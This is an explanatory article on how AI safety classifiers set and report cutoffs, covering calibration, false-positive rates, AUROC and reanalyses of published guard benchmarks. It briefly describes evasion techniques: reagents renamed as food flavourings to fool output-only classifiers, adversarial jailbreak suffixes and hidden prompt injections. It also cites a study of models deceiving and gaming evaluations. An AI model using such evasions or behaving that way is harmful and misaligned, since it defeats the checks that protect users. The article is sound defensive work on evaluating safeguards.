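# Cutoffs and calibration in comparisons of AI safety classifiers

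## How a safety classifier turns a score into a decision

A safety classifier, or guard, labels the text entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies run guards alongside chatbots and software agents because users still find ways to get models to answer requests they were trained to refuse. A guard may be a small text classifier, a language model fine-tuned for the task, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal states as input.

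Most guards give each input a score, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be unsafe. The guard then compares the score with a cutoff, which most papers call a threshold. It flags the input if the score is at or above the cutoff and lets it through otherwise. Anyone who can see the scores can move the cutoff without retraining the guard, so two teams can run the same guard and get quite different numbers of blocked users and missed attacks. A guard's rank in a published comparison therefore depends on both the chosen cutoff and how well its scores separate harmful inputs from benign ones.

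### Where guards sit

The simplest place for a guard is before the model, where it reads the user's prompt. A guard can also read the model's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model trained at Meta to do both jobs, with different instructions for each. A guard that reads answers has less time, because the user may already be reading while the model writes. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) scores the answer again after each sentence and stops the model once the score reaches the cutoff.

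A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content, though. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could make a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Their replacement classifier at Anthropic reads the answer together with the prompt.

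A probe uses internal states that the model computes anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, which makes it an efficient first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) pairs a probe with a separate language model and uses two cutoffs. The system passes inputs that score at or below the lower cutoff, flags those that score at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model.

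The consequence of a flag also varies, and this affects how low a cutoff can reasonably be. In one two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a flag from the first guard only sent the exchange to a second, more compute-intensive guard, which received about 10% of traffic. A flag from the second guard meant a refusal, so they set its cutoff to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes probes that can intervene while the model is generating, plus scans that block unsafe outputs in certain conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes guards that hand a blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic sets those guards to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses, and calls this a "safety margin".

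### From two tokens to a score

A language-model guard answers in words, so getting a number out of it takes a small calculation. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a raw number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to begin its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe", and they read the score off the probability of that first token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the usual version. Call the logit of "unsafe" u and the logit of "safe" s, ignore every other token, and apply softmax to the pair:

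score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The score equals 1 / (1 + exp(s − u)), where u and s are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", so it depends only on the gap between them. With u = 3 and s = 2 the score is 0.73, and with equal logits it is 0.5. A guard that always prints the more likely of the two tokens therefore has a default cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.7 requires the "unsafe" logit to be about 0.85 higher than the "safe" logit, while a cutoff of 0.3 flags an input even when the "unsafe" logit is about 0.85 lower.

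The same calculation works for guards that use other verdict words. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to nine guards, some of which answer "yes" or "no", or "harmful" or "unharmful". However, the calculation discards the probability given to all other tokens. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, "safe" 0.01, and the remaining 0.97 to tokens that are not verdicts. The renormalised score for "unsafe" is 0.67, which looks fairly confident. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-token score throughout but keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control, which seems sensible.

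Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), added two adjustable terms. Their guard answers "Yes" (a violation) or "No", and its score is

score = (exp(Y/T) + α) / (exp(Y/T) + exp(N/T) + 2α)

where Y and N are the log-likelihoods of the two words. A temperature T above 1, or an α above 0, pulls scores towards the middle. Neither can carry a score across 0.5, so the default decision stays the same, but a cutoff of 0.7 will flag different inputs under different settings. The team's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which gives back the plain two-token formula.

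Choosing the likeliest label is equivalent to using a cutoff of 0.5 only when a guard has two labels. *DARWIN* (2026) used two decision rules for six guards. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for ShieldGemma, and parses the printed label for the other five. One of those five, YuFeng-XGuard, prints either a code for "safe" or one of several codes for particular risks. If "safe" has a probability of 0.4 and three risk codes have 0.2 each, "safe" is the likeliest label even though the risk codes have a combined probability of 0.6.

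Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a strict mode, which counts that label as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Qwen3Guard's first output token carries no verdict, and Wang and Li argue that this rules out a movable cutoff. Their claim looks too strong, because the verdict comes a little later as a token whose logits anyone running the open weights can read.

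Other guards return less information. The language-model classifier that Kramár and colleagues prompt returns only a decision. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a Microsoft service that returned whole numbers from 0 to 6, so they tried each value from 1 to 6 as the cutoff. When a guard scores several kinds of harm separately, the overall score is usually the highest of them, so each added category gives a benign prompt another chance to be flagged.

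### Ten prompts at three cutoffs

Suppose a safety classifier scores ten prompts. The five harmful ones get 0.97, 0.88, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.34. The five benign ones get 0.62, 0.41, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.03. Wang and Li's software offers cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which this example also uses.

Each cutoff sorts the prompts into four groups: harmful prompts the guard flags (true positives, TP), benign prompts it flags (false positives, FP), harmful prompts it misses (false negatives, FN) and benign prompts it passes (true negatives, TN). The number of prompts in each group makes up a confusion matrix, and the standard measures are ratios of these counts.

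- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, TP / (TP + FN). Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), and the miss rate is one minus it.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct, TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 combines precision and detection rate: 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

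| Cutoff | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Detection rate | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 71% | 0.83 |

All three rows describe the same guard. If a results table gave only F1, readers could mistake them for three guards of increasing quality, and the one that seemed best would block two in five harmless prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards on reasoning models, treats a high F1 as a sign that a guard blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass. The last row shows that a guard can have a high F1 and still block much of the safe content. F1 ignores true negatives, so two false alarms affect it equally whether there are five benign prompts or five thousand.

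A guard's operating point is its FPR and detection rate at one cutoff on one set of inputs. It depends on the inputs as well as the cutoff. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 with its native safe/unsafe label and measured 85% detection at a 9% FPR on a curated set of violations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions hidden in the data that software agents read, the same guard and rule detected 54% at a 10% FPR.

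Published results may also use a different cutoff from the one intended for deployment. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Bangla prompts, sets a cutoff of 0.43 for research and 0.35 for deployment, where the lower cutoff should catch more harmful prompts. Unless otherwise noted, its experiments with target models use 0.43.

A guard's FPR also depends on what a paper counts as one input. *DreamGuard* (2026) evaluates guards on whole agent runs and counts a run as flagged if the guard intervenes at any point. A guard with a 1% FPR per step would flag about 18% of harmless twenty-step runs if its errors were independent. False positives accumulate in the same way when a guard checks text as it streams. To limit this, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row.

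### The ROC curve and the area under it

On a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, the cutoff of 0.7 is at (0, 0.6), 0.5 is at (0.2, 0.8), and 0.3 is at (0.4, 1). A cutoff above 0.97 flags nothing, so it is at (0, 0), and a cutoff of 0 flags everything, so it is at (1, 1).

Lowering the cutoff past one prompt at a time traces a line through these points. Each harmful prompt moves the line one step up, and each benign prompt moves it one step to the right. For these ten prompts, the line goes up the left edge to 0.6, right to 0.2, up to 0.8, right to 0.4, up to 1, and then along the top. This line is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows every operating point the guard can reach on these prompts, and choosing a cutoff means choosing a point on it.

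The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so AUROC is 0.88. A guard that scored at random would average 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, and is about 0.90 here. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the share of test inputs that are harmful. Neither metric uses a cutoff, which makes them useful for comparing guards but means they cannot give the false-alarm rate at the cutoff in use.

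### Why precision collapses on real traffic

That dependence comes from precision itself. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are harmful, and for a guard at a given operating point

precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

The better of the two Llama Guard 3 results is 85% detection at a 9% FPR. On a test set that is half harmful, this gives a precision of 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.045), or 90%, and an F1 of 0.88. If only 1% of inputs are harmful, the same guard with the same cutoff and error rates has a precision of 8.7% and an F1 of 0.16. Out of 10,000 prompts, it catches 85 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 891 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged prompts are benign.

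At 1% prevalence and 85% detection, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.86% for half the flags to be correct. Deployers therefore tend to start by setting a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept, and to keep it small.

### Ranking, calibration and cutoff

A guard's scores can be good or bad in three separate ways. The first is how well they rank harmful inputs above benign ones, which AUROC measures. The second is probability calibration, or how accurate the scores are as probabilities, and the usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. If a guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the inputs it scores 0.8 are harmful. The third is where the scores lie relative to the cutoff, which determines the operating point.

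One line of arithmetic pulls them apart. Replace every score with its square:

new score = score²

Squaring keeps positive numbers in the same order, so the ten prompts rank as before and AUROC is still 0.88. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the guard now flags three harmful prompts and no benign ones, instead of four harmful and one benign. Squaring also changes the probability of harm that each score corresponds to. If 80% of the inputs that scored 0.8 were harmful, those inputs now score 0.64, but 80% of them are still harmful. Moving the cutoff to 0.25 restores all the original decisions but doesn't correct the probabilities.

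An update to a deployed guard can combine these effects. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology guard on its Fable 5 model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the guard diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. According to the announcement, the guard became better at telling benign requests from risky ones, and its boundary also moved to allow more requests. The first change improves ranking, while the second trades fewer false alarms for more misses. The 85% figure cannot show how much each change contributed.

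An unchanged cutoff can also go wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language models with updated versions. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.0058 in each of their 18 main comparisons, so a team monitoring only ranking would have seen almost no change.

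## Finding the cutoff behind a published result

Tables of guard results rarely have a column for the cutoff, so readers usually have to piece it together from the methods section, the prompts and the appendices. For each guard in a table, look for four things:

1. How the researchers turned the guard's output into a flag. Some papers give a number. Others say "default", "native mode" or "parsed label", which usually means that the guard's likelier verdict decided.
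2. Who chose that rule. It may have been the guard's developer, the people running the benchmark, or the developer of a competing guard.
3. Which data they used to choose it. A cutoff tuned on the test items themselves gives a better result than the guard would get on new inputs.
4. Whether the results include the false-positive rate, or specificity, which is one minus it.

If the FPR is missing, it can often be recovered. A table that gives detection rate, precision and the number of harmful and benign items contains enough information:

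FPR = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × (harmful items / benign items)

For the ten prompts in the earlier example, the cutoff of 0.3 had a detection rate of 1 and a precision of 5/7, so the formula gives the correct FPR of 40%. Neither F1 alone nor accuracy alone is enough to recover the FPR. If every test item is harmful, the FPR is undefined, and a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

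Papers vary a lot in which metrics they report. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from the written policies of real organisations, gives FPR, detection rate and F1 for each guard, which makes some results much easier to interpret. On items based on Northern Illinois University's rules, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has an FPR of zero, but it detects less than 1% of the harmful items. By contrast, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares models on internal policies by accuracy alone. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scores 46.3%, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors are false alarms and how many are misses.

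### Where cutoffs come from

The most common rule is to take the more likely of two verdict words, which is the same as a cutoff of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.5 as common practice and argues that it is often a poor choice. For calibrated scores, it is the right cutoff only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Even a stated cutoff of 0.5 can mean different things. For example, DuoGuard, a small guard model, gives a separate probability for each of 12 kinds of harm. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) flagged an input if any of the 12 exceeded 0.5.

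A second source is the developer's default. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran most guards as their developers document and ranked them by average F1 over three datasets, with separate charts for detection rate and specificity. It made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested. Some guards have no complete default because they expect the user to supply a policy. For ShieldGemma, Artificial Analysis wrote a guideline that covers more than the guard's four advertised harm categories. Changing the wording of such a policy can shift every score, which has much the same effect as moving the cutoff.

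Developers also use defaults when they compare their own guard with competitors. The model card *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF* reports F1 for the SingGuard models in a reasoning mode, while the competing guards run in their "native inference modes". This is a reasonable way to test products as shipped, but it doesn't show whether a competitor would have done better at another cutoff.

Some guards have two built-in settings, such as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. Readers can conclude little from a Qwen3Guard result unless they know which mode produced it. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, its detection rate differed by 37 percentage points between the two modes.

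Commercial moderation services often return a severity level instead of a probability. Tasawong and colleagues found services that return "low", "medium" or "high", and others that return whole numbers from 0 to 7. They converted the levels to numbers to calculate AUPRC. A team that wants a yes-or-no decision has to pick a level as its cutoff, and a scale from 0 to 7 allows only seven cutoffs besides the one that flags everything. It may be that none of them produces a false-positive rate close to the team's target, such as 1%.

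Researchers can also tune a cutoff on validation data, separate from the test items, often by picking the cutoff with the best F1. The published cutoff may differ from the one this tuning produced, so it is worth checking. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that can allow a software agent's plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. They write that they selected its two cutoffs on 63 validation plans, but they report 0.30 and 0.10 as the best pair on those plans and use 0.75 and 0.70.

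Hossain and colleagues defend the choice by reporting that the deployed pair picks the right action slightly more often on test data, 0.667 of the time against 0.651. They take this as confirmation that no test data influenced the cutoffs, but tuning on the test data would produce the same pattern. The two figures also don't fit the 128 test plans, where 85 correct decisions would give 0.664 and 86 would give 0.672. They do fit 42 and 41 correct out of 63, the size of the validation set, so they may come from there and differ by only one plan.

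The last source is the test data. Tasawong and colleagues plotted F1 against the cutoff for three models on their own benchmark, which has 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a cutoff of about 0.1 and fell as the cutoff rose. The third model, Gemma-3 27B, is a general language model that they prompted to act as a guard without training it for the task. Its F1 hardly changed with the cutoff, and it tended to flag too much. A comparison at 0.5 would therefore have understated the two guards' performance while barely affecting Gemma's.

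This is good evidence that 0.5 was the wrong cutoff for those two guards on that benchmark, but weaker evidence for using 0.1 elsewhere. The same items were used to choose the cutoff and compute the F1, so the peak F1 is somewhat optimistic. F1 ignores true negatives, so its best cutoff tends to be below 0.5 even when scores are well calibrated. Harmful and benign items are also about equally common in two of the benchmark's three parts. If only 1% of inputs were harmful, the best cutoff for F1 would be higher.

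### What a ranking by detection rate can show

Harsh and colleagues presented their benchmark at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They ran 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts, of which 43,393 were harmful. They ranked the guards by detection rate because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content, which may be true for many deployments. But a guard can raise its detection rate by flagging more texts, safe ones included, and one that flagged every text would have ranked first.

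The paper does not report FPRs, but they can be calculated from the published detection rates and precision using the formula above. The table gives the results for seven of the guards, with Qwen3Guard in both modes.

| Guard | Rank by detection rate | Detection rate | Precision | FPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 1 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 2 | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
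| WildGuard 7B | 3 | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| PoliteGuard 110M | 9 | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 10 | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11 | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 13 | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first but flagged nearly half of the benign texts. Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, and they acknowledge that it would have ranked 10th with the same outputs if that label had counted as safe. PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, ranked above ShieldGemma and Llama Guard even though it could barely tell harmful texts (59% flagged) from benign ones (54% flagged).

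The paper also reports AUROC, which normally covers all cutoffs, but its values match those calculated from the guards' yes-or-no decisions. With only one operating point per guard, the area is the average of the detection rate and specificity. Qwen3Guard's 0.689 is the average of 84% and 54%, so it describes the strict mode and not performance at other cutoffs. The AUROC values confirm the calculated FPRs, but the paper's chart of confusion matrices conflicts with them, implying an FPR of about 21% for GPT-OSS Safeguard. The chart also implies a precision of 59%, where the results table has 81%, so the chart is probably wrong.

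The paper's section on "threshold sensitivity" could mislead a reader looking for the guards' cutoff, because it varies the threshold for labelling texts harmful. All the benign texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automatic toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text from this collection harmful if its highest toxicity score exceeded 0.5. When they varied this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen3Guard, Nemotron Safety and WildGuard stayed in the top three. The guards' decisions never changed, so the test shows that the ranking holds under different definitions of harm, but not what would happen at different guard cutoffs.

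Lowering the boundary to 0.3 relabels 28,459 of the 35,938 benign texts as harmful, so 79% of the benign texts had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the false alarms must therefore be on borderline material, and the FPR of 46% does not mean that Qwen3Guard would block 46% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

The ranking shows which guards, as configured, caught the most harmful text in this collection. A team that runs the guards in exactly this way and can tolerate almost any number of false alarms could use it directly. The ranking can't show which guard best separates harmful from benign text, because the calculated FPRs range from 7% to 54%. It also gives little support to the paper's conclusion that larger guards are no safer. Harsh and colleagues themselves suggest that developers may have trained larger models to be more conservative about flagging. If so, a lower cutoff would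 remove some of the larger guards' apparent weakness.

### Safety-Flag

A fairer design gives every model the same items, includes as many benign items as harmful ones, and reports both error rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) did this with 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, covering material including jailbreak attempts, offensive dialogue, implicit hate speech and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The study tested six general-purpose language models, four dedicated guards and three further models for reference. It released each model's decision on every item, along with the score where the model provided one.

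Hu had the general-purpose models choose between A (flag the content) and B (leave it alone). Hu took the model's choice as the decision and used the probabilities of the two letters as the score, so the cutoff was effectively 0.5. Hu ran the guard models through their own interfaces and took their scores from their own verdict words.

| Model | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
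| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The guards' figures leave out one of the seven benchmarks, a set of everyday moral judgements, because the guards were not built for that task. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo had the higher accuracy, 68% to Llama's 54%, but accuracy alone does not show that the two models fail in opposite ways. These patterns are unlikely to be sampling noise, because the direction of each model's errors stayed the same when any one benchmark was left out and when the sample was cut to 50 items per benchmark.

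All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted number. As with ShieldGemma's temperature setting, this changed no decisions at the 0.5 cutoff. Sending uncertain items to a human reviewer helped more with some models than with others. When reviewers took the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate on the remaining items fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

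Hu then asked which general-purpose model would be cheapest to deploy, using the formula

cost = (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × miss cost × miss rate

where the miss cost is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. The study tried five levels of prevalence, from 1% to 50%, and miss costs of 1, 5 and 10. Qwen2.5-32B was cheapest in nine of the 15 combinations. OLMo won five, all with prevalence of 10% or less, and Gemma won only when half the items were harmful and a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. (Qwen2.5-32B ran only once and at mixed numerical precision, so Hu leaves it out of the main ranking.)

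The best model therefore depends on how common harm is and on the cost assigned to a miss. But the calculation holds every model at its default cutoff, where even the best model can do worse than flagging nothing or flagging everything. At 1% prevalence and a miss cost of 1, OLMo's cost is 0.102, mostly from false alarms, while the cost of flagging nothing is 0.010. Flagging nothing has a lower cost than OLMo in all five combinations that OLMo wins. In the one combination that Gemma wins, flagging everything has a cost of 0.500, compared with Gemma's 0.511.

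In the six combinations where Qwen2.5-32B loses, all the default cutoffs are badly wrong for the stated costs, so the losses are not really evidence for choosing OLMo or Gemma. A deployer should move the cutoff before switching models, since moving it far enough can make any of these models flag nothing or everything.

### Does the choice of model set the error profile?

Hu concludes that temperature scaling and human review leave a model's mix of false alarms and misses unchanged, so the choice of model determines that mix. This is correct as long as the cutoff stays at 0.5. A deployer who can read the scores can instead lower the cutoff for a model that misses too much or raise it for one that flags too much.

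ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest miss rates of the four guards in the study, at 50% and 35%, and FPRs below 5%. They are also the two guards whose F1 peaked near a cutoff of 0.1 in tests by Tasawong and colleagues. Many of those misses seem likely to come from a cutoff that is too high, although the benchmarks differ, so the best cutoff may differ too. Hu attributes ShieldGemma's misses largely to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. Both explanations can be true. A lower cutoff would catch harmful items with middling scores, but not those that the guard scored as low as benign ones.

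The study's prompt tests also show that a model's profile can change with the prompt. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" and reran four models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 cases, the model's main type of error reversed. On the moral-judgement benchmark, OLMo went from a 3% FPR and an 80% miss rate to a 73% FPR and a 2% miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B's main type of error did not reverse, but its FPR on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

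A model's bias toward one answer letter raises or lowers its score for "flag" regardless of the content. If the shift were the same for every item, swapping the letters would have the same effect as moving the cutoff. Real shifts are surely less uniform, but a profile that depends on which letter means "flag" is a poor basis for calling one model cautious and another permissive. Hu therefore keeps the prompt and letter order fixed when comparing models.

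Moving the cutoff can only reach points on the model's ROC curve, so if a model ranks harmful and benign items poorly, reducing one kind of error will greatly increase the other. The study does not print ROC curves, but others could draw them for most of the models from its released scores.

Overconfidence also makes the right cutoff harder to find. The fitted temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, so its logit gaps were far too large. A gap of 9 gives a raw score of 0.9999 but a corrected score of 0.73. Someone who tried raw cutoffs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 might see almost no change and conclude that the model could not be tuned, even though the useful cutoffs were much closer to 1. This could also explain why changing the cutoff had little effect on Gemma-3 27B in the Southeast Asian benchmark. Tasawong and colleagues found that the models they examined gave extreme scores even to ambiguous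 items, so few inputs would score between one cutoff and the next.

### When the cutoff matters little

Some rankings depend little on the cutoff. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 1,052 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as deception and gaming of evaluations. A separate judge model checked each response against a list of weighted warning signs, and the score was the weighted share of signs present. The main results count a response as risky if its score exceeds 0.3. When the researchers moved this cutoff between 0.1 and 0.5, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between any two cutoffs.

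This is reassuring about their ranking, but it does not carry over to guards. In the study, one judge scores every model's behavior in the same way, so a score of 0.3 means roughly the same thing for each model. In a comparison of guards, each produces its own scores. A 0.3 from ShieldGemma and a 0.3 from Llama Guard may correspond to very different chances of harm, so a shared cutoff can be much stricter for one guard than for the other.

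The cutoff also matters little when the decision depends on something other than the score. The NEXUS monitor checks an agent's plan against nine fixed rules, which cover problems such as missing permissions and irreversible actions, and searches it for passwords and other sensitive data. It uses its learned risk score mostly to choose between blocking a plan that has one critical violation and asking the user to confirm it. Across the range of cutoffs that Hossain and colleagues tried, the monitor caught about 94% of unsafe plans and stopped 4% of safe ones, and only its choice among the four possible actions changed much.

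Hossain and colleagues got this result on 128 synthetic plans that they generated from templates, so real agents could well produce more cases that no rule covers. They acknowledge that more plans of medium risk would make the cutoffs matter again. They also tested the risk score without the rules, at a cutoff of 0.70, and it caught only 38% of unsafe plans while stopping no safe ones. A team using that score alone would have good reason to try a lower cutoff.

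Some comparisons hold even when the cutoffs are unmatched. If one guard has both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR than another on the same items, it would still detect more if its cutoff were lowered until the FPRs matched, because lowering a cutoff never reduces detection. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard in loose mode detected 47% of harmful texts at a 7% FPR, while GPT-OSS Safeguard detected 25% at a slightly higher FPR. Qwen3Guard is therefore better on those texts at about that FPR. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard detected more harmful texts than Nemotron Safety but also flagged more benign ones, so those results don't show which guard would detect more at the same FPR.

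## What threshold-free metrics show and hide

AUROC doesn't use a cutoff, so researchers can use it to compare classifiers without matching their cutoffs. Papers on probes and other detectors that read a model's internal states often report it as their main result. But a guard with a high AUROC can still miss almost every example of a particular attack at the false-positive rate its deployer has chosen.

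### The case for AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare a guard that outputs probabilities with a probe that outputs unbounded numbers, without working out which cutoffs correspond. AUROC also stays the same when the share of harmful inputs changes, as long as the distribution of scores within each class does not.

Another argument for AUROC comes from dominance. If guard A's ROC curve lies above guard B's everywhere, A detects more than B at every FPR. For any prevalence, and however much harm a miss does, A then has a cutoff that does at least as well as B's best one. A also has the larger area under its curve, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) uses this to motivate the area as a summary. But a larger area doesn't mean that the curve is higher everywhere, and even when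 it is, A's advantage depends on someone setting its cutoff well.

AUROC is also fairly precise on small test sets, because every harmful and benign input contributes to it. With 500 of each, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.008 under a common approximation.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, recommend AUROC for comparing classifiers before anyone knows where they will be deployed. They reason that correcting any misordered pair of neighbouring inputs in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, and without a deployment in mind, there is no reason to value one correction over another.

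### Where curves cross

Guards are built for deployment, and most deployments need a low FPR. AUROC is the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so FPRs above 50%, where a guard would be useless, get half the weight. FPRs below 1% get a hundredth of it. If two guards both detect every attack at FPRs above 1%, but below 1% one detects none and the other detects all of them, their AUROCs differ by only 0.01.

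This puts a limit on what AUROC can guarantee. For a false-positive budget b, the lowest detection rate consistent with a given AUROC is

minimum detection = (AUROC − (1 − b)) / b

or zero if that is negative. At a 1% budget, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees 50% detection, but an AUROC of 0.99 or less guarantees nothing. At the 0.1% flag rate that Anthropic used for the second guard in its two-stage system, the AUROC would have to exceed 0.999. Real guards usually do much better than the minimum, but AUROC can't show by how much.

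It also can't show which of two guards is better at low FPRs if their curves cross. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on data from other sources. One test used 339 prompt injections and 339 harmless prompts with attack-like wording. The table compares a simple word-frequency model (TF-IDF) with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model.

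| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

The word-frequency model ranks prompts better overall, but DeBERTa detects more at false positive rates (FPRs) of 1% and 5%. The evidence for this reversal is weak. The figures are averages over three training splits, and DeBERTa's detection rate at 1% FPR had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. With 339 benign prompts, a 1% FPR is also only about three false positives.

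The test of harmful requests against ordinary instructions gives a steadier example. A hybrid detector that passed uncertain prompts to a second model had an AUROC of 0.784, but at 1% FPR it detected none of the harmful requests in any of the three splits. The word-frequency model had a lower AUROC, 0.673, but detected 11% of them.

AUROC was still often a decent guide in this study. In the other three comparisons, including one on data similar to the training data, the trained detector with the highest AUROC was also the best at 1% FPR or within two percentage points of the best.

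Akinrele and Gowda suggest that some good rankers did badly at strict cutoffs because they were poorly calibrated, though they acknowledge that they did not measure calibration. Poor calibration can't explain the detection rates above, because they were read off the ROC curve, which does not change under temperature scaling or any other order-preserving correction. Those rates are low because the classifiers rank too many benign prompts near the top. Calibration could matter for the F1 results, which use a cutoff carried over from validation data.

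### How an AUROC of 0.942 can mean 11% detection

To see what detection rate an AUROC would normally suggest, assume that harmful and benign scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and let z be how many standard deviations the cutoff lies above the benign mean. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

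where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.942 gives d = 2.22. A 5% FPR puts the cutoff at z = 1.645, so the detection rate is Φ(0.58), or about 72%. At 1% FPR, where z = 2.33, it is about 46%.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.942 for the detector MTK on SAA jailbreaks against Llama-2. These attacks add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. With the cutoff set for a 5% FPR on real user prompts, MTK detected 11.4% of them.

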